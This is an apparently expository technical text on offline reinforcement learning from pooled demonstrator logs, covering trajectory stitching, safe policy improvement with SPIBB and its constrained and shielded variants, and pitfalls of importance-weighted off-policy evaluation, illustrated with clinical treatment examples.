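The value-guided policy acts in each state like the person with the highest $V_i(s)$, and chooses again in the next state. It is at least as good as the best demonstrator, provided that each person's actions depend only on the state. To prove this, suppose person $i$ is the best in state $s$. That person's value is the reward for the next step plus their value from the state after it, which cannot exceed $V_{\max}$ there:

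$$V_{\max}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V_i(s')\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V_{\max}(s')\big].$$

The right-hand side describes one step of the value-guided policy. Applying the same inequality to $V_{\max}(s')$, and repeating this for $n$ steps, gives

$$V_{\max}(s) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n V_{\max}(s_n)\Big],$$

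where the value-guided policy takes all the actions. If the policy's runs end after a bounded number of steps, or if $\gamma < 1$ and rewards are bounded, the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. The expected return of the policy from $s$ is then at least $V_{\max}(s)$. Averaging over starting states shows that it does at least as well as any one person.

Combining demonstrators state by state beats all of them whenever switching between them partway through improves the result. In the three-cell corridor, the combined policy follows the left-walker in cell 1 and the right-walker in cell 3, and averages 1.33 steps. In cells A and B, it always follows the demonstrator who leaves.

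The guarantee covers the return but not safety limits. Suppose each shortcut on the two-stage route saves time. The policy may follow the first person through the shortcut at stage 1. At stage 2, the second person is faster, so the policy follows that person through the second shortcut. Taking both shortcuts exceeds the budget on every run.

The main difficulty is learning the values, which takes many runs for each person in each state. Suppose 80% of one doctor's patients in some state survive, and 75% of another's. To measure the difference with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, we would need about 556 patients per doctor in that one state. The busiest doctor in the steroid study by Soni and colleagues had 192 patients in total. The two groups of patients would also have to be comparable, since a doctor with sicker patients would seem less skilled than he or she is.

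Estimation errors can add up over a run. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the policy may pick a demonstrator whose value is up to $2\varepsilon$ below the best. Over $T$ steps, this weakens the guarantee by up to $2\varepsilon T$, or 40 percentage points for 20 steps with errors of one point. Errors are also likely to affect which demonstrator the policy picks, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often an overestimate based on few records.

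Chess has far more data. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) trained one model to predict both the next move and the result of the game, using 256 million positions from games by players rated 400 to 2899. But the model distinguishes players by skill level rather than by name. From a log without names or ratings, one can estimate only how well the crowd as a whole does from each state, which is not enough for the value-guided policy.

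### Joining parts of different runs

A value-guided policy may complete a route that no demonstrator took from start to finish, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one person always collects only the first of two keys, another always collects only the second, and each key is worth one point. The policy can follow the first person to the first key and then switch to the second person, for a total of two points. However, the second person is never holding the first key in the log, so their value in that state is an extrapolation.

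Ghugare and colleagues built a task like this, with two programs as the demonstrators. They tested clones that take the desired goal or return as an extra input, and asked for a return of 2 although no run had earned more than 1. Such clones aren't guaranteed to stitch together parts of different runs, because they learn only from pairs within the same run.

The main tests were in mazes. Earlier studies had used maze data to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs in those tests already occurred together in training. They therefore collected new data in which each demonstrator stayed in its own region of the maze. Two popular methods struggled on routes between regions. Neither adding data nor adding network layers helped the larger of the two much.

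Creating training examples that cross from one run to another did help. The program takes a recorded state, action and goal, and looks for another run that passes close to the goal. It then replaces the goal with a later point on that run. The recorded action is still a sensible first step towards the new goal. These examples improved both methods in five of the six maze tasks, and raised performance by a factor of up to 2.5 across all the experiments. Creating them requires a reliable way to judge which states are close together, which is hard to find when the states are images.

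Another way to stitch is to learn values with temporal-difference methods. These estimate a state's value from the reward for the next step and the current estimate for the state after it. If two runs cross, later rewards in one run can therefore change the estimates for earlier states in the other. Monte Carlo methods learn from the total return of each complete run, and the usual view was that they could not stitch.

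Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question this view because runs rarely cross in realistic tasks. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. Any stitching in such tasks has to rely on a network that treats similar states alike, and a Monte Carlo method can use the same network.

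The experiments used a grid on which a program moves boxes. In one version, the program practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, at least one box was already in place during practice, but none was during the test. Monte Carlo methods did stitch, especially in the second version. Temporal-difference methods were slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference than the kind of method.

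This does not contradict the finding by Ghugare and colleagues that larger networks did not help, because they enlarged a network that imitates actions, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged one that estimates values. The programs on the grid also collected their own experience, so they could try things that a fixed log of human behaviour may not contain.

Stitching became unreliable with several boxes. While moving them to the opposite quarter, a program could leave some halfway and carry another ahead, producing an arrangement it had never seen in training. Even temporal-difference methods could fail in such arrangements. A policy that joins parts of different people's runs can face the same problem, because each person's part of the route may begin in a state that only that person knows how to reach.

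## Can pooled logs serve as a safe baseline for policy improvement?

A policy that departs from what people did may do better than all of them, or much worse. Safe policy improvement limits the risk of doing worse. The new policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy, $\zeta$ is the margin by which the new policy may fall short, and $\delta$ is the chance that it falls short by more. If the return is the survival rate, $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a hospital can be 95% confident that the new policy costs at most two percentage points of survival.

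### Keeping the baseline where records are few

An action with few records can look excellent by luck. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose SPIBB, a method that copies the baseline wherever the log has few records.

SPIBB counts how often the log records each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, and estimates the rewards and the probability of each next state. If a state-action pair has fewer records than the user's threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the remaining probability goes to whichever action with enough records has the highest estimated value. Changing the policy changes these values, so SPIBB recalculates them and reassigns the probabilities until both stop changing.

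Suppose the baseline in some state waits in 60% of cases, gives drug A in 30% and gives drug B in 10%, and the log has 120, 60 and 20 records of these choices. With a threshold of 50 records, the new policy still gives drug B in 10% of cases, however good or bad its 20 results look. In the other 90%, it either waits or gives drug A, whichever has the higher estimated value.

With probability $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

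$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $\hat J$ is the return in the model estimated from the log. The formula subtracts the estimated improvement from an error term that shrinks as the threshold rises.

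The error term is very large in practice. One standard test task has 50 states, 4 actions and a return of at most 1, and researchers have used a threshold of 7 for it. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives an error term of about 280. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 56 million records of every pair where the new policy departs from the baseline. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with realistic amounts of data is therefore experimental. In the 2019 paper by Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB did better than earlier methods across 100,000 random logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of results. A variant that may take rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline, but never more often, has no such proof, yet it was even safer in the tests. Later work, such as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), aims to reduce the number of records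 needed.

### Estimating the baseline from the log

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which hospital records do not contain. Simão and colleagues replace them with a clone $\hat\pi_b$ and split the comparison into two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi_b)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi_b) - J(\pi_b)\big].$$

The SPIBB theorem covers the improvement over the clone. For the difference between the clone and the true baseline, they prove that the margin grows by at most

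$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The chance of failure rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 2\delta'$. What counts is the number of runs, not the number of records, because the records within a run depend on each other.

No choice of threshold reduces this extra margin. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues remark, one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. If the steroid data have 81 kinds of patient, two actions and 5,322 runs, and $\delta' = 5\%$, the extra margin is about 43% of the return from earning the largest reward at every step.

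They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, with 1,000 logs of each size. The table shows average scores. The clone is a neural network, and Soft-SPIBB is a version that allows small changes even where there are few records.

| Policy | Logs of 3,000 records | Logs of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Clone of the baseline | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| SPIBB, starting from the clone | 2.29 | 2.97 |
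| Soft-SPIBB, starting from the clone | 2.48 | 3.30 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 | 0.25 |

A single policy produced these logs, so pooling cannot explain why the clone scored well below the policy it copied. With the smaller logs, SPIBB did little more than make up this loss. It beat the true baseline for 58% of the smaller logs and 97% of the larger ones.

### The extension to several people

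These theorems assume that one memoryless policy produced the log. In their paper on occupancy, Laroche and colleagues point out that this is generally false in healthcare, where different doctors follow the same patient. They extend the proof with one more term. Let $\hat\pi_{\text{visit}}$ be the clone fitted to a finite pooled log:

$$J(\pi) - J(\text{mixture}) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{visit}})\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi_{\text{visit}}) - J(\pi_{\text{visit}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\text{visit}}) - J(\text{mixture})\big].$$

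The brackets contain, in order, the improvement over the clone, the error from limited data, and the effect of mixing demonstrators state by state. The last bracket is zero by the occupancy theorem, so the guarantee applies to pooled logs with no increase in the margin.

The clone needs discounted counts, though, because SPIBB works with a discounted return. If $t_k$ is the step of record $k$, the clone is

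$$\hat\pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_k \gamma^{t_k}\,\mathbf{1}(s_k = s,\, a_k = a)}{\sum_k \gamma^{t_k}\,\mathbf{1}(s_k = s)}.$$

Plain counts work in the long run for one memoryless demonstrator, because that person's action probabilities in a state are the same at every step. In a pooled log, different people may dominate the early and late visits to a state, and plain counts then give the wrong weights.

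The dosing example, with nine doses and a stop on the tenth day, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each dose earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The doctor's discounted return is 6.13. A clone with discounted counts also earns 6.13, but one with plain counts earns only 4.74. A new policy that earns 5.5 would look like an improvement on the plain clone while being worse than the doctor. (The counts that SPIBB compares with its threshold stay plain, because they measure how much data there is.)

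### What the guarantee promises

With high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most a small margin below the weighted average of the demonstrators' expected returns. Suppose three doctors with equal shares of the patients have survival rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. The new policy's survival rate then only has to reach 70% minus the margin, so it may be far worse than the best doctor's. Adding an equal share of records from a fourth doctor with a survival rate of 50% would lower the baseline to 65%. The baseline is the average return of the logged runs, so anyone can calculate it without fitting a policy.

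The guarantee also applies only to the average over starting states. Some versions of SPIBB have the stronger guarantee that the new policy is nearly as good as the baseline from every state. But with a pooled log the baseline is the clone, which can be worse than every demonstrator from a particular state. For example, from cell 2 of the three-cell corridor, both walkers take 2 steps, while the exact visit-weighted average takes 8/3 ≈ 2.67. A new policy that takes 2.6 steps from there would satisfy this guarantee there but be slower than both walkers.

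A pooled baseline hides more when the demonstrators differ more. George, Van Rompaey and Noel (2026), in *Inter-anesthesiologist Practice Variation in Vasopressor Administration for Intraoperative Hypotension*, studied 2,146 episodes of low blood pressure during surgery under 20 anaesthesiologists. After adjusting for the patients and operations, they estimated that the chance of a recorded dose of a drug to raise blood pressure ranged from 3.7% to 52.2% across anaesthesiologists. *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* describes three styles of treatment even among intensive care staff who read identical case descriptions. Professional background did not explain who had which style.

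SPIBB needs some of this variation. If everyone did the same thing in a state, every alternative would stay below the threshold and the new policy could not change anything there. Even when treatment varies, the variation may be too small to show what works. In preliminary results from *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024), information about clinicians' actions did not significantly improve predictions of how the severity of sepsis would change.

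### Adding safety limits

SPIBB as described so far protects only the return. Suppose each shortcut earns 1 on the two-stage route, where the budget is one shortcut per run. With enough records, SPIBB chooses both shortcuts every time. This raises the return from 1 to 2, as the guarantee allows, but every run exceeds the budget.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several rewards and costs at once. The new policy must be nearly as good as the baseline on each of them. In every state, its choices must do at least as well as the baseline's on every objective under the estimated model. The method can also guarantee that an average cost stays within a fixed limit if the estimated cost is far enough below that limit. Otherwise, it reports no solution.

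On the two-stage route, the pooled clone takes each shortcut in half of its runs, so this rule allows a policy to take each one at most that often. The reward rules out taking them less often. This leaves only the clone, which exceeds the budget in a quarter of its runs.

Satija and colleagues assume a single known baseline and leave logs from several unknown policies to future work. The occupancy argument should close this gap, since it covers average costs as well as returns. However, their method allows each objective its own discount factor, and the visit-weighted average depends on that factor. A single clone may therefore not match the demonstrators on every objective unless its state includes the step number.

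A limit on the total cost of each run can be expressed as a limit on an average if the state includes the cost so far. Suppose all runs have the same length, and the last step adds a charge of 1 if the total is over budget. The expected charge is then the probability that a run goes over budget, and the constrained method can keep it close to the demonstrators' average. A margin of two percentage points would still allow overruns in 2% of runs, even if no demonstrator ever had one.

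In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and falls back on it without checking. They estimate a range for every transition probability and calculate each action's worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state. A shield then removes overly risky actions from both the baseline and the new policy. In a maze with moving ghosts, the worst 1% of 1,000 repetitions with the shield scored better than the average without it.

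The shield requires a list of unsafe states and possible transitions. It does not account for risk taken earlier in the run, so on the two-stage route it could prevent the second shortcut only if the state included that risk. It also spreads the removed probability equally over all permitted actions, including any that no demonstrator took. The guarantee on the new policy's return is then relative to the shielded baseline, which may score lower than the demonstrators did.

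### Baselines that lose the guarantee

The last bracket in the three-part comparison is zero only for the visit-weighted average with complete states. For the fixed-weight average in the three-cell corridor, it is −1.33. A new policy that takes 3 steps improves on this baseline but is still one step slower than either person. The same can happen if the baseline is a clone trained on a log that omits the cell, or a model that outputs the mean action.

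Missing information can also make the estimated improvement wrong. In the steroid study by Soni and colleagues, 45.7% of patients who got an early steroid died in hospital, compared with 32.5% of the others, but the patients on steroids were sicker to begin with. A learner whose state left out severity could attribute the extra deaths to steroids and stop giving them. The count threshold would not prevent this, because the log has 1,294 patients with the early steroid and 4,028 without it, and large counts do not correct for the difference in severity.

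### How evaluation from logs can mislead

People usually want to estimate a new policy's return before deploying it, and when a trial is too risky, they have to do so from the log. Satija and colleagues did this for sepsis treatment with the records of 20,954 patients. A policy that maximised survival without safety constraints had an estimated return of 97.7 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians. Taken literally, the policy's estimate means that almost every patient would survive. But the policy recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually give none. Satija and colleagues warn that such estimates are only a proxy for real performance.

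The usual method is to give more weight to logged outcomes that the new policy would make more likely. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, describe three ways to do it, each using ratios between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy behind the log:

- Whole-run weighting multiplies the ratios for all of a run's actions and applies the product to the run's return.
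- Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward by the ratios up to that step only.
- State-action weighting multiplies each reward by how much more often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step.

On the two-stage route with a reward of 1 per shortcut, a new policy that always takes both shortcuts has a true value of 2. Half of the logged runs take a shortcut only at stage 1, and the other half only at stage 2. The pooled clone takes each shortcut with probability 1/2, so an evaluator who uses the clone to compute the ratios gives each shortcut a ratio of 2 and each safe road a ratio of 0.

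| Weighting | Runs with the shortcut at stage 1 | Runs with the shortcut at stage 2 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per decision | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| State-action | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every action of the new policy appears in half of the runs, so the standard coverage check passes. But whole-run and per-decision weighting need the policy's sequences of actions to appear too, and no logged run has two shortcuts. The ratios are calculated as if the clone had produced the log, in which case a quarter of the runs would have both shortcuts. Whole-run weighting would estimate the new policy's overrun rate at 0%, when it is actually 100%.

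The error remains even if the log contains every sequence. Suppose each person takes their usual shortcut in 90% of runs and, independently, the other in 10%. Both shortcuts then occur in 9% of runs. Whole-run weighting gives $0.09 \times 4 \times 2 = 0.72$, per-decision weighting gives 1.36, and state-action weighting gives 2. More runs of the same kind would not change these numbers.

Calculating the ratios from the whole history, as the memory rule does, fixes this. After one shortcut, the chance of another in this log is 18% rather than 50%. The ratios for a run with both shortcuts then multiply to $1/0.09$, and whole-run weighting gives the correct value of 2. In the original log, the chance of a second shortcut after the first is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the evaluator can see that this method won't work with that log.

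Zhou and colleagues recommend using history for a different reason. They assume that a memoryless policy produced the log, and prove that estimating this policy from longer histories makes whole-run and per-decision weighting less variable in large samples but more biased in small ones. Longer histories also make state-action weighting more variable. With a pooled log, whole-run and per-decision weighting can be correct only if the policy estimate uses history.

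State-action weighting gets the right answer here because it uses only average visits, which are the same for the clone and the demonstrators. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, use an estimated pooled policy in this way and report more accurate estimates. But the method cannot estimate how often single runs exceed a budget, and it requires complete states. Suppose each of the two drugs that are safe only separately adds 1 to a policy's value, and giving both on one day subtracts 10. A policy that gives both is worth −8, but if the state omits the drugs already given, state-action weighting values it at 2, because no logged patient got both.

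If the log records who made each run, an evaluator can also keep each person's runs separate. In *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, Lai, Zou and Song (2020) calculate one estimate per demonstrator, using that person's own probabilities, and weight each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. With variances of 1 and 9, equal weights would give a combined variance of 2.5, worse than using the better estimate alone, while the best weights reduce it to 0.9. The method requires every demonstrator to sometimes take each action that the new policy takes. Neither person does so on the two-stage route, so the method would not apply there.

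Recent work on logs from several policies mostly addresses other questions. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tests estimators on logs from up to five policies, but only on single-decision tasks, where switching policies partway through is impossible. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) addresses how much data to collect from each policy.

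Confidence intervals can also mislead. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes them by simulating new logs from an estimated policy, assuming that a single policy produced the original log. For the two-stage route, this method would simulate some runs with no shortcut and some with two, although the real log contains neither.

### Choosing a baseline

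The table compares four baselines. The guarantees assume that new runs start like the logged ones, and those for clones also assume unlimited data.

| Baseline | What it guarantees | What it needs | Checks before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vetted demonstrator | That person's return and costs, including those of the worst runs | Names in the log, and a person who has handled all kinds of cases | New runs to confirm the person's results |
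| A person drawn for each run | The average return, and the same spread of total costs as in the log | The people themselves, or a separate policy for each | Each person's costs separately |
| Pooled clone | The average return and average costs | Complete states, complete runs and suitably discounted counts | Trial runs, to compare total costs and run lengths with the log |
| Clone with memory | The same distribution of runs as in the log | Much more data, and demonstrators who knew nothing important that the log omits | Trial runs, and tests for treating its own actions as evidence |

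Of these baselines, only a vetted demonstrator can set the standard at the best person's level. Choosing that person from the log is risky, though. If ten doctors each treat 50 patients and all have a true survival rate of 70%, the highest observed rate among them will average about 80% by luck alone. A hospital should therefore confirm its choice on patients whose records weren't used to make it. The other doctors' records could still help estimate how patients respond to treatment, but the SPIBB theorems assume that the baseline itself produced the log.

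Picking one demonstrator at random for each run is the easiest baseline to check, because the logged runs already show how it behaves. If 1% of the logged runs went over budget, about 1% of new runs will too.

The log is direct evidence only about the pooled clone's averages, not about its individual runs. This also matters for methods such as *SNPL* (2025) that return to the baseline when no new policy passes their tests. If the baseline is a pooled clone, returning to it could introduce overruns that the demonstrators never had.

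A clone with memory avoids this in principle, but it is hard to improve with SPIBB because each history becomes a separate state. With ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 512 possible histories before the last one. The 5,322 runs of the steroid study would give about ten records for each history if they were spread evenly. Adding only the cost so far, or the drugs already given, to the state leaves many more records per state and may be enough when the limit is known.

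Trial runs can take place in a simulator or under a doctor's supervision. A hospital would need about 300 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs break a limit. A simulator built from the same log may have the same gaps. For example, if the log omits the drugs already given, the simulator will too, and it will show no harm from combining drugs.
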